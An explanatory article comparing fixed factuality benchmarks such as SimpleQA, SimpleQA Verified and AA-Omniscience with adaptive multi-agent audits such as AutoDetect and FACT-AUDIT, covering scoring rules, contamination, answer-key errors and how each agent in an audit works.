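# Adaptive multi-agent audits of language model factuality compared with fixed benchmarks

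## What is the difference between a fixed factuality benchmark and an adaptive audit?

A factuality benchmark measures how often a language model gets facts right. Usually its makers write the questions and answers in advance and put the same set to every model, which makes it a fixed, or static, benchmark. In an adaptive audit, an examiner chooses or writes the next question based on what the model has just got wrong, much as in an oral exam. Two models that go through the same audit may therefore never face the same question. Since about 2023, the examiner has often been another language model, or several sharing the work. The model being tested is called the target model.

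Researchers don't all count the same things as factual errors. Factuality usually means agreement with the world as reliable outside sources describe it. "Hallucination" is used more loosely. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for false outputs and for answers that evidence doesn't support. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) limits it to output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with text the user supplied. Under this narrower definition, an answer can be a factual error without being a hallucination, or the reverse. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. "Tokyo, 2021" is a factual error, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it isn't a hallucination, because it fits the training data. A model can therefore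 fail a factuality test, which checks answers against the outside world, without having made anything up. If a model is instead given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true, because it contradicts the document.

### Answering a question and judging a claim

Factuality is hard to measure because a long answer can contain dozens of separate claims. Test makers therefore narrow the task in two ways that are easy to confuse.

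One way to test factuality is to ask short questions with a single answer. SimpleQA, the fixed benchmark that Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, includes questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), and each reply counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The other way is to give the model a statement and ask whether it is true. Annotators wrote the 185,445 claims in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) from Wikipedia sentences and deliberately altered many of them, and a system must label each claim Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Info. *FACT-AUDIT* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an adaptive audit, uses nearly the same three labels and also has the target model justify its verdict.

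Judging a claim differs from answering a question because a question usually contains the information needed to find its answer, while a false claim may not contain enough to find the evidence against it. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." The sentence that refutes it describes Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island, but the claim doesn't mention Hawaii.

The scores also aren't directly comparable. With three equally common labels, blind guessing gets about 33% of claims right, while a blind guess at a name or a date is almost always wrong. The third label also means different things, since "not attempted" records that the model declined to answer, while "not enough information" is a verdict about the evidence and is sometimes correct. The rules for earning credit differ too. Thorne and colleagues required a system to return the right evidence along with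 a Supported or Refuted label, and their best system scored 31.87% under that rule and 50.91% without it. In FACT-AUDIT, a model can give the correct verdict and still fail because its explanation is bad. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answers 38% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and fails 12% of its cases in FACT-AUDIT. Given these differences, the two figures don't conflict, and subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

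Tests also differ in whether the model has access to documents. In a closed-book test, the model answers from what it learned in training, without documents or search. Some FACT-AUDIT cases are closed-book, while others give the target model evidence or a simulated social media thread along with the claim.

### Fixed, refreshed and adaptive tests

Imagine a target model that gets 98 capital cities in 100 right but only 40 treaty dates in 100.

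A fixed benchmark might ask the imaginary model 100 questions, 90 on capitals and 10 on treaties. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, define this kind of test as a set of inputs, a set of expected outputs (the answer key) and a scoring function. The model scores about 92%. If a second model scores 85%, the scores are easy to compare because both models answered the same questions and were graded against the same key. But about six of the first model's eight errors concern treaties, and ten questions are too few to show why it gets treaties wrong.

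Fixed benchmarks also become less useful over time, through contamination and saturation. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid when developers train on web text and test makers publish their questions online. If the 100 questions leak, the imaginary model may score 99% on them and still miss most other treaty dates. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recall in *Dynabench* that when researchers introduced GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, in 2018, they thought solving it was beyond the methods of the day, but it saturated within a year.

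A refreshed benchmark deals with leaks by replacing its questions from time to time. LiveBench, for instance, adds and updates questions every few months, using recent sources such as the past year's mathematics competitions. Bang and colleagues go further and generate new questions for every evaluation. They acknowledge that this can conflict with reproducibility, because a score means little unless different versions of the test yield nearly the same one. For the imaginary model, a fresh set of 90 capitals and 10 treaties brings the score from 99% back down to about 92%, which exposes the memorized answers. But the new set still has only ten questions on treaties, because whoever refreshes it doesn't consider how this model answered the last one.

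In an adaptive audit that is exactly what the examiner takes into account. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, write the rule as

$$x_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{H}_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_t$ records the first $t$ test cases and whether the target model failed each one, and $\pi$ is the policy for picking or writing the next case, $x_{t+1}$. In a fixed or refreshed benchmark, the next case does not depend on $\mathcal{H}_t$.

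Suppose the audit of the imaginary model opens with ten questions about capitals and ten about treaties. The model misses six, all about treaties, so the second round consists of 20 treaty questions. It misses 12. Many of these errors involve treaties that came into force some time after they were signed. For example, when asked when the Treaty of Versailles took effect, the model gives 1919, the year it was signed, instead of 1920. The third round consists of 20 questions of that sort, and the model misses 18. It has now missed 36 of 60 questions, a failure rate of 60%, compared with 8% on the fixed benchmark.

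Both figures are correct. The 8% describes the model on a mixture of questions that somebody chose beforehand, and the 60% applies to the areas where the search ended up. The audit found a specific confusion that a developer might be able to fix, which the benchmark could hardly have found with ten treaty questions.

Many researchers call both refreshed and adaptive tests "dynamic". The survey by Chen and colleagues groups LiveBench, which is refreshed, with TreeEval, in which a model writes follow-up questions in response to earlier answers. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024) also applies the word to evaluators, for tests that reuse the same questions but have a language model rate the replies. A test graded this way can still be entirely fixed. It is adaptive only if later cases depend on earlier answers.

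An adaptive auditor can pick questions from an existing bank, which already has an answer key, or generate new ones, which need a new standard of correctness. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two approaches and generates new questions. A team of agents usually writes the new questions and grades the answers. An agent here is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools or a memory, working as one part of a larger procedure. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, one agent decides what kind of question to try next, a second writes it and a third checks it. The target model answers, and a judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers, scores the answer without seeing why the other agents chose the question.

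Grading is easier with an answer key. Wei and colleagues read 300 replies that their judge had graded against a key and disagreed with two of the grades. Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, had GPT-4 grade another model's answers from its own knowledge, and 18 of 100 judgments were wrong. The models and questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is wide.

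### From human question writers to agents

People wrote questions to fool particular models before agents did. In 2019, participants in a task called FEVER 2.0 wrote claims to fool fact-checking systems that others had built with the FEVER data, according to *CFEVER* (2024), which presents a Chinese dataset of the same type. Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a public web platform for this approach. A person types in an example, the target model responds at once, and if the model gets it wrong, other people check that the example was sound. Across the first four tasks (inference between sentences, question answering, sentiment and hate speech), validated model errors made up between 33% and 44% of all examples. But fooling models by hand gets harder as they improve. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, a predecessor of Dynabench, fewer than one in ten attempts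 by crowd workers produced a verified error. In 2023, Bai and colleagues had a language model write the questions, citing leakage and the limits of human annotation. GPT-4 wrote 10,000 questions across 1,000 subject areas and graded the answers. In a further procedure, it asked follow-up questions based on the target model's replies, but only after correct answers, to see how deep the knowledge went. FACT-AUDIT and the other recent audits mostly follow up on errors.

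### The case for adapting the test, and the main worry

Lin and colleagues argue for adaptive audits by listing the problems with fixed fact-checking datasets. Human annotation is expensive and limits the range of situations these datasets cover, while agents can keep producing cases as long as someone pays for the computation. Published test data leak into training data, which is less likely to happen with cases that agents write during the audit. (The facts behind those cases may well be in the training data, but a closed-book test is supposed to measure knowledge of those facts.) A fixed dataset also can't be used to follow up a weakness once it is found.

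Khairy and colleagues found failures in 7.1% of cases with their adaptive search and 2.9% with random probing. Their target models were meeting assistants that answer from a transcript, so the test measured faithfulness to a document rather than factuality. The comparison is still useful because it sets adaptive questions against other new questions instead of an old benchmark. It also shows that the yield of an adaptive search can be modest.

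The remaining argument is that most fact-checking benchmarks score only the verdict, and a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In an example from Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly labels as "Factual" the claim that bamboo can grow up to 35 inches in a day, but its explanation converts 35 inches to 91 centimetres instead of 88.9. An accuracy score would miss this error. An error of about two centimetres may not reveal much about a model's ability to check facts, but grading explanations would also catch worse reasoning.

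The main worry is that a test that changes for each model may not give comparable scores. Kiela and colleagues thought this was probably the biggest obstacle to adopting Dynabench. They replied that machine translation researchers had long accepted that scores on the 2014 and 2016 test sets were not comparable. That is a fair answer for a test that changes each year, because everyone who enters in 2016 gets the 2016 questions, but it doesn't help when the questions change from one model to the next.

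There is evidence that the choice of target model affects the results. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined datasets that people had written to fool a particular model. Targeting a stronger model made the questions harder for all models, but the target's own performance suffered disproportionately. In an adaptive audit, every model is the target of its own test. These handicaps may roughly cancel out, or the search may find one model's weak spots faster than another's for reasons unrelated to how many each has.

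Huang and colleagues warn that ambiguous prompts and wrong reference answers can look like failures of the target model. A fixed benchmark has such errors too, but their number doesn't grow during testing. An adaptive audit may add more of them because it follows up on apparent failures. For example, if an agent writes 1919 into the answer key as the year the Treaty of Versailles took effect, a model that correctly answers 1920 is marked wrong, and the next round includes more questions about treaties.

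## What do fixed factuality benchmarks measure, and where do they fall short?

A fixed benchmark has one answer key, so its makers can check the key before anyone uses it and others can keep checking it afterwards, as both have done with SimpleQA.

### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

According to *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), OpenAI hired AI trainers to browse the web and write short questions with answers. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept only the 4,326 questions on which the two agreed. As a final check, a third trainer answered a random 1,000 of these and disagreed with the answer key on 5.6%. OpenAI's researchers read those cases and attributed half to mistakes by the third trainer or the automatic grader. The other half were real faults,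 such as ambiguous questions or websites that contradicted each other. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty, which would limit even a perfect model to a score of around 97%.

Most SimpleQA questions had to draw a wrong answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two of OpenAI's own models. The benchmark was therefore adversarial towards particular models from the start, even though every model since has faced the same questions. GPT-4o's 38% is a score on questions that trainers kept partly because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had got them wrong, not an estimate of how often GPT-4o gets facts right in general. (The score isn't close to zero because a question could qualify if only GPT-3.5 got it wrong.) Phang and colleagues found that this kind of selection hurts the targeted model's score most, so SimpleQA may make GPT-4o's rivals look a little better than they are by comparison.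 Unlike an adaptive audit, though, SimpleQA selected for failure only once, in 2024, and the effect probably matters less now that newer models have replaced GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

### What SimpleQA Verified repaired

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) reviewed SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and kept 1,000 for *SimpleQA Verified*. They found that the coverage was narrower than the number of questions suggested. For example, 119 questions (2.7%) are about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Nearly a third of the answers are dates, and another 24% are people's names. They suspect that the question writers had the wrong incentives. A writer who has found one kind of question that models get wrong can presumably write many more from the same few web pages.

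They kept only one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, and removed some of the questions with the most common types of answer. They also dropped 809 questions for a reason unrelated to quality, which was that the publishers of the source pages had restricted how AI companies may use their sites.

Haas and colleagues had 1,218 questions left when they began checking for wrong labels. They compared the answer key with the cited pages and with answers from models that could search the web, corrected what they could, and dropped 145 questions because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. That is 12%, four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. But OpenAI's estimate came from a random sample, and these 1,218 questions were not random. Whenever Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude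 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This keeps a test hard, but a question that three good models all appear to get wrong is also more likely to have a mistake in its key. Selecting questions that models fail therefore collects faulty questions as well as difficult ones, in both fixed tests and adaptive audits.

The repairs changed the scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.0% on the 1,218 questions and 58.4% once Haas and colleagues had removed the disputed ones and set acceptable ranges for numbers. (For the longitude of Lilongwe, anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 now counts.) To leave room for improvement, they then removed another 73 questions that the leading models all got right, and Gemini's score fell to 55.6%. It had scored 55.1% on the original SimpleQA, so anyone who compared only those last two scores would miss that the corrections had raised the score and the harder selection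 had lowered it.

They also looked for weaknesses in the grading by having the judge grade the same answers ten times at a higher randomness setting, then reading the answers whose grades varied most. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The answer key gives 200, and a model had answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. Whether that is correct depends on how precise the answer must be, so the new grading instructions state the acceptable range.

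### Saturation and harder tests

Whether SimpleQA is saturated depends on whether the model may search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so perhaps two points remain to be gained, and the remaining failures may be due as much to errors in the answer key as to the model. Models answering without search had more room to improve. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports 54.5% on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, a pace that would saturate the benchmark within a few years.

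One response to saturation is to test more kinds of tasks. The FACTS suite has four parts: closed-book trivia, questions that need a web search, questions about images, and questions that the model must answer from a supplied document. A typical search question asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, whom the model must first identify. All models use the same search tool, so differences between search engines don't affect the scores. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%. That score is an average over four rather different skills, so it is hard to interpret without the score for each part. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than its predecessor on the search questions and 35% fewer on the trivia. Models in general did worst on the image questions.

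Fan and colleagues made their test harder by having the target model hold a conversation. HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, one after each of the target model's first two replies. Only the opening questions are fixed, so two models that start from the same question may soon be discussing different things. The follow-ups depend on the target model's answers, as in an adaptive audit, but they are meant to continue the conversation naturally, not to find errors.

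The target model must cite a source for each factual claim. The judge checks individual claims by retrieving and reading the cited sources, except in programming, where it assesses whole replies. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support it. In the results that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search performed best, but its average hallucination rate was still 30.2%. Without search the rate was 60.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with reasoning and search, had a rate of 38.2%. Newer models have since replaced these, but GPT-5, which did so well on SimpleQA, came out only months before them. The contrast between its SimpleQA score and these hallucination rates is good evidence that short questions with one answer cover a small part of what people ask models to do.

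In the conversations that required citations, models hallucinated more in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a model's first reply reappeared later. Single questions can't reveal these problems. In programming conversations, the hallucination rate tended to fall in later turns, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

HalluHard also checks whether cited sources support a model's claims, whereas most factuality tests have been criticized for grading only the answer. On the research questions, Opus 4.5 with search got the reference itself wrong for 7.0% of claims, and for 29.5% the cited source didn't support the claim. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. This was partly because the models couldn't open many papers, which were available only as PDF files. One model cited the SimpleQA paper, with all the details correct, for the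 claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although SimpleQA expressly excludes such questions. A grader that only confirmed that the paper exists would have accepted this citation.

Fan and colleagues' remedy was to change what the model had to supply and what the judge had to check. An entirely fixed test could do the same, since neither change requires adapting the questions to the target model. But grading becomes harder than in SimpleQA, where one-line answers left the judge far less room for error. Two postgraduate students took about ten hours to annotate ten replies containing just over 120 claims. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and the judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%.

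### What does a "hallucination rate" divide by what?

Fan and colleagues also asked models short questions about obscure but real artworks and papers, and about invented ones. Models often responded that they didn't recognise the invented items. They were more likely to guess about the obscure ones, where a guess has some chance of being right.

Guessing is also what most scoring rules reward. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, argued that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. The score that Haas and colleagues report for SimpleQA Verified only partly avoids this. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. With $c$ correct and $i$ incorrect answers to $N$ questions, it simplifies to

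$$F = \frac{2c}{N + c + i}$$

One more guess adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. On average, a guess raises the score $F$ whenever its chance of being right is greater than $F/2$. For a model that scores 55.6%, that threshold is about 28%.

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test with a stricter scoring rule. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Declining to answer counts as zero, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. A language model agent wrote the original 6,000 questions, which were the same for every model. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe filtering the questions to keep them difficult for the leading models of the time, so these questions too were selected partly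 because models failed them.

The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate excludes questions that a model answered correctly and gives the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining. As the technology news site The Decoder wrote, a high value "indicates overconfidence, not ignorance".

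Some have mistaken the hallucination rate for a share of all answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and reports that Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Under that definition, the two figures couldn't total more than 100%, but they add up to 142%. The 88% is actually a share of the 46% of questions that Gemini 3 Pro didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions.

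The table shows four models from autumn 2026, with scores from that page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect, out of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
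| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 answers far more questions correctly and is also wrong about ten times as often. Which one is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, each wrong answer cancels one right answer, which may be fair for trivia questions but is surely too lenient for questions about drug doses.

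The hallucination rate is informative only alongside accuracy, because it can also get worse while a model makes fewer errors. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines 30. Its rate is 40%, or 20 of the 50 it did not answer correctly. A better version answers 80 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines 10. It makes half as many errors, but its rate is 50%. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out, so its rate is 0% even though it answers no questions.

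The research group Epoch AI takes the opposite approach to guessing. When it runs SimpleQA Verified, it now tells every model that wrong answers carry no penalty and asks for a best guess. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that, when given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% of the time, so the share of correct answers reflected willingness to guess as well as knowledge. With the new instruction, the models that Epoch AI retested declined less than 1% of the time on average, down from 15%. Both approaches are reasonable, but Epoch AI's figure is closer to what a model knows, while the net score also depends on whether the model can tell when it doesn't know.

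### What repeating a question reveals

A model could answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another, and these percentages might not show it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a single run per question for AA-Omniscience. That is enough for a stable average over thousands of questions, because lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out, but it reveals little about how reliably a model answers any particular question.

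When OpenAI's researchers asked their models the same SimpleQA questions 100 times, the answers that came back more often were more likely to be correct. Repetition can therefore expose guesses that would pass for knowledge in a single run. Requiring a correct answer every time is also a much tougher standard. If a model is right 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, its chance of being right 100 times in a row is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam applies this standard to easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the leading model got 92.4% of them right every time.

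Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked five leading chatbots the same 22 questions of public interest every day for ten weeks in 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People annotated the replies for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

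Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many chatbot answers were reliable, and that no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. In a handful of cases, however, a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Chatbots also presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four.

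SimpleQA couldn't have caught the outdated answers, since its trainers had to avoid facts that change. That rule keeps the answer key correct for longer, but it excludes errors that can cost somebody a benefit payment. Full Fact's test can catch those errors, but its twenty-two questions are far too few to estimate how often a chatbot is wrong in general, and repeating them for ten weeks doesn't make them more representative. Repetition alone also can't explain why an answer changes from one day to the next. The cause might be chance, different search results or an update to the product.

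### Secret questions and comparable scores

Publishing a benchmark's questions makes it more likely that models will be trained on them, which is known as contamination. Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated on SimpleQA Verified. Outsiders can rarely confirm or rule out such a suspicion, because they can't inspect the training data. Contamination is easier to detect if the test makers keep some similar questions private, because a model that trained on the published questions should score higher on those than on the private ones.

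In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If leaked questions were inflating scores for most models, the public average would have been noticeably higher. A single contaminated model could still go unnoticed among 86, though comparing its own two scores should reveal it. The FACTS suite also has private questions, held by Kaggle, a data science competition platform. Its closed-book part has 1,052 public questions and 1,052 private ones.

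However, outsiders cannot check a private question set for faults. Haas and colleagues could find the Colombian municipalities and the disputed answers only because OpenAI had published its questions, answer key and sources. Releasing some of the questions and withholding the rest is a sensible compromise, as long as both parts come from the same process, so that faults in the public part are evidence of the quality of the private part. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises to publish the results in full, and the first report includes the questions and reference answers, so developers could train later models on them.

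The greatest strength of a fixed benchmark is that a difference between two scores is easy to interpret. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about three points either way due to chance in which questions were chosen. The rise from 54.5% to 72.1% between two generations of Gemini is far larger than that, so most of it must come from the models. Using the same questions for both models makes small differences easier to interpret, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

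This holds only while the test stays the same. When Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience in October 2026, most models' scores fell although no model had become worse. Epoch AI had to retire its earlier SimpleQA Verified scores in August 2026 after adding a few sentences to the prompt. Both organizations could make old and new results comparable again by running older models on the new version, since the questions don't depend on which model answers them.

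## How does a team of agents build a fact-checking test around one model?

FACT-AUDIT starts from a list of test scenarios, or categories of test case, such as claims that need several steps of reasoning. Five agents, all running on GPT-4o, turn the list into roughly a thousand cases for one target model and add scenarios to the list where the model does badly. Lin and colleagues presented the method at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025 and applied it to 13 target models in turn.

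### AutoDetect, the forerunner

The loop closely follows the one in *AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which was modeled on school exams and looks for individual models' weaknesses in following instructions, mathematics and Python programming. An Examiner agent divides a task into categories and each category into points to test. A Questioner writes five questions on each point, then ten more, one at a time, after reading earlier questions and their scores. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to each question and grades the target model's reply from 1 to 10, with 3 or less counting as a failure. An Assessor reads the failures and proposes new points to test.

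Dividing up the task first helps keep the search from concentrating on one flaw. Cheng and colleagues tested how well Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, follows instructions. The model failed 72.9% of the time on prompts from OPRO, a rival search method, and 56.8% of the time on prompts from AutoDetect. But OPRO kept exploiting the same weaknesses, so a developer would have learned less from its higher failure rate.

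Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the weaknesses were real by training models on the questions and reference answers. Llama 2 7B's score on IFEval, a fixed benchmark for following instructions, rose from 32.3% to 42.5%. Training on questions from Self-Instruct, a method that doesn't use the model's mistakes, raised it only to 35.7%. Questions AutoDetect wrote for Llama 2 7B also helped that model more than questions it wrote for GPT-3.5. This is good evidence that the search finds something specific to the target model, although a weak model may simply learn more from questions at its level.

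The answer key was the weak point. Three annotators reviewed a sample of 150 cases and found 98% of the questions reasonable but only 87.3% of GPT-4's reference answers correct.

FACT-AUDIT keeps AutoDetect's loop and its cut-off of 3, and several of its prompts match AutoDetect's almost word for word. Lin and colleagues adapted the loop to fact-checking by supplying evidence or comment threads with some claims and by grading the target model's justification as well as its verdict. They also added a longer procedure for preparing reference answers and an agent that inspects the first cases. They list the lack of a training step among FACT-AUDIT's limitations.

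### What each agent receives and produces

The table lists the agents in the order they act. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses words. At 0, the model always picks the most likely next word, and at 1 its replies vary from one run to the next.

| Agent | Receives | Produces | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquirer | The list of scenarios and the name of one of them | Ten seed cases | 0 |
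| Quality Inspector | The ten seed cases | The same cases, unchanged or revised | 0 |
| Evaluator | A case and the target model's reply | A reference answer, a comment and a grade | 1 for draft answers, 0 for checking them |
| Prober | Earlier cases from the scenario, with their grades | One new, harder case | 1 |
| Appraiser | The scenarios with their average grades, and failed cases | A new scenario or a stop signal | 1 |

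The target model runs at temperature 0. It never sees the grades or comments, so it can't learn from them during the audit.

### Scenarios and seed cases

The Appraiser keeps a list of scenarios grouped into three categories. Complex claims need detailed analysis and support from several sources. Fake news is fabricated or distorted to mislead people. Social rumours spread quickly before anyone has verified them. One fake news scenario covers articles whose headline or caption doesn't match the content, and wishful and fearful rumours have separate scenarios under social rumours. Every audit starts from the same list, which Lin and colleagues based on earlier fact-checking research.

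For each scenario, the Inquirer writes ten seed cases. A case has four parts:

- a key point, which is a short sentence on what the case is meant to test
- a source claim, which the target model has to verify
- auxiliary information, which may be evidence, a comment thread or nothing at all
- a test mode, which determines what kind of auxiliary information the case contains

None of these parts records whether the claim is true. The Inquirer can write a claim without deciding on a verdict, and the Evaluator has to work out the correct verdict later.

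The Inquirer chooses whichever of three test modes seems to suit the case. One of them, claim mode, is closed-book, meaning the model gets no reference material. A published example in this mode consists only of the claim that alligators live in New York City's sewers.

Evidence mode adds at least four passages, some supporting the claim, some contradicting it and some neutral. Lin and colleagues instruct the Inquirer to quote these word for word from Wikipedia, but they describe no search tool for this step, so the passages apparently come from GPT-4o's memory.

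The third mode, "wisdom of crowds", supplies a simulated social media thread. In one published case, the claim is that a private organization has built a secret Moon colony for celebrities. One imaginary user suspects a marketing stunt for a film, and another recalls a false rumour about a Mars mission. Lin and colleagues allow the thread to be noisy as long as it helps to settle the claim. Since the same GPT-4o agent writes the claim and the comments, this mode tests whether the target model can use planted hints. Real threads may contain no useful hints, or their users may be confidently wrong.

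The Quality Inspector then reviews the ten cases together. For cases in evidence mode, it first uses Wikipedia's search interface to roughly check the passages. It then considers whether each claim matters to the scenario, the key point is clear, the auxiliary information fits the test mode and the ten topics differ enough. In Lin and colleagues' pseudocode, the Inspector only accepts or rejects cases, but under its prompt it rewrites any that fall short.

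The seed cases for the starting scenarios should be nearly the same for every target model because the Inquirer and the Inspector both run at temperature 0. An audit therefore begins much like a fixed benchmark and adapts to the target model only later.

### The reference answer, the grade and the memory

The Evaluator first needs a correct answer to grade against. Three copies of GPT-4o each draft an answer at temperature 1 and vote on the best. A further check at temperature 0 either keeps the winning answer or corrects it.

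The three copies receive the same prompt as the target model. It contains the claim, any auxiliary information and an instruction to give a verdict of Factual, Non-Factual or Not Enough Information, followed by a justification. In claim mode, therefore, the answer key depends on what GPT-4o learned in training. Voting can remove an occasional error, but not one that all three copies make.

The Evaluator compares the target model's reply with the reference answer, writes a comment and then gives a whole-number grade from 1 to 10. Its instructions put correctness first and also list relevance, soundness and completeness. The grade may not exceed 3 if the verdict is wrong, or if the verdict is right but the justification is poor. Lin and colleagues don't define "poor" or tell the target model how detailed its justification should be.

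Each graded case adds one record to a shared memory:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{(x, r, s, c)\}$$

Here $x$ is the test case, $r$ the target model's response, $s$ the grade and $c$ the Evaluator's comment. The Prober and the Appraiser get information about the target model only from these records, so a wrong grade affects what they do next.

### Harder cases and new scenarios

After the Evaluator grades a scenario's seed cases, the Prober writes new ones. Its prompt includes ten earlier cases with their key points and grades, and the Prober must write a case likely to earn a grade below 3. The case must cover a new topic in no more than 512 words, and a human fact-checker with common sense should be able to settle it. The target model answers, the Evaluator grades the answer, and the Prober reads the memory, which now includes this case, before writing another.

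Anyone rebuilding this step would have to fill in two missing details. Lin and colleagues instruct the Prober to study the target model's answers and the Evaluator's comments, but their prompt template has no place for either. The template also includes ten earlier cases, with no rule for choosing them once the memory holds more than ten. AutoDetect ranks earlier questions by score at this point, which would be sensible here too.

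The Prober continues until the scenario reaches a limit of 30 iterations. Every case total that Lin and colleagues report is a multiple of 30, so the limit probably includes the ten seed cases and leaves 20 for the Prober. In their pseudocode, the Prober's cases skip the Quality Inspector and go straight to the target model, so if the count of 20 is right, two-thirds of the cases in an audit are never inspected. Inspection matters here because the Prober aims for low grades, and a muddled claim can get one as easily as a difficult claim.

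After the agents finish all the scenarios, the Appraiser looks for gaps in the list. It receives the average grade for each scenario and a set of failed cases, then either proposes one new scenario, with an explanation, or signals to stop. A proposal passes a separate check only if it covers something important, differs enough from the existing scenarios and needs no images or other media. An accepted scenario then goes through the whole procedure, beginning with ten seed cases. In the audit of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, the Appraiser added a scenario about reasoning from aggregated statistics.

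The adaptation thus happens at two levels:

$$x_{\text{next}} \sim \rho(\mathcal{M}), \qquad \Theta_{i+1} \sim \pi(\Theta_{i+1} \mid \Theta_i, \mathcal{M})$$

The Prober, $\rho$, draws the next case based on what is in memory about the current scenario. The Appraiser, $\pi$, updates the list of scenarios from $\Theta_i$ to $\Theta_{i+1}$. Lin and colleagues justify concentrating on weak spots by appeal to importance sampling, which estimates an average from deliberately unrepresentative samples by reweighting them.

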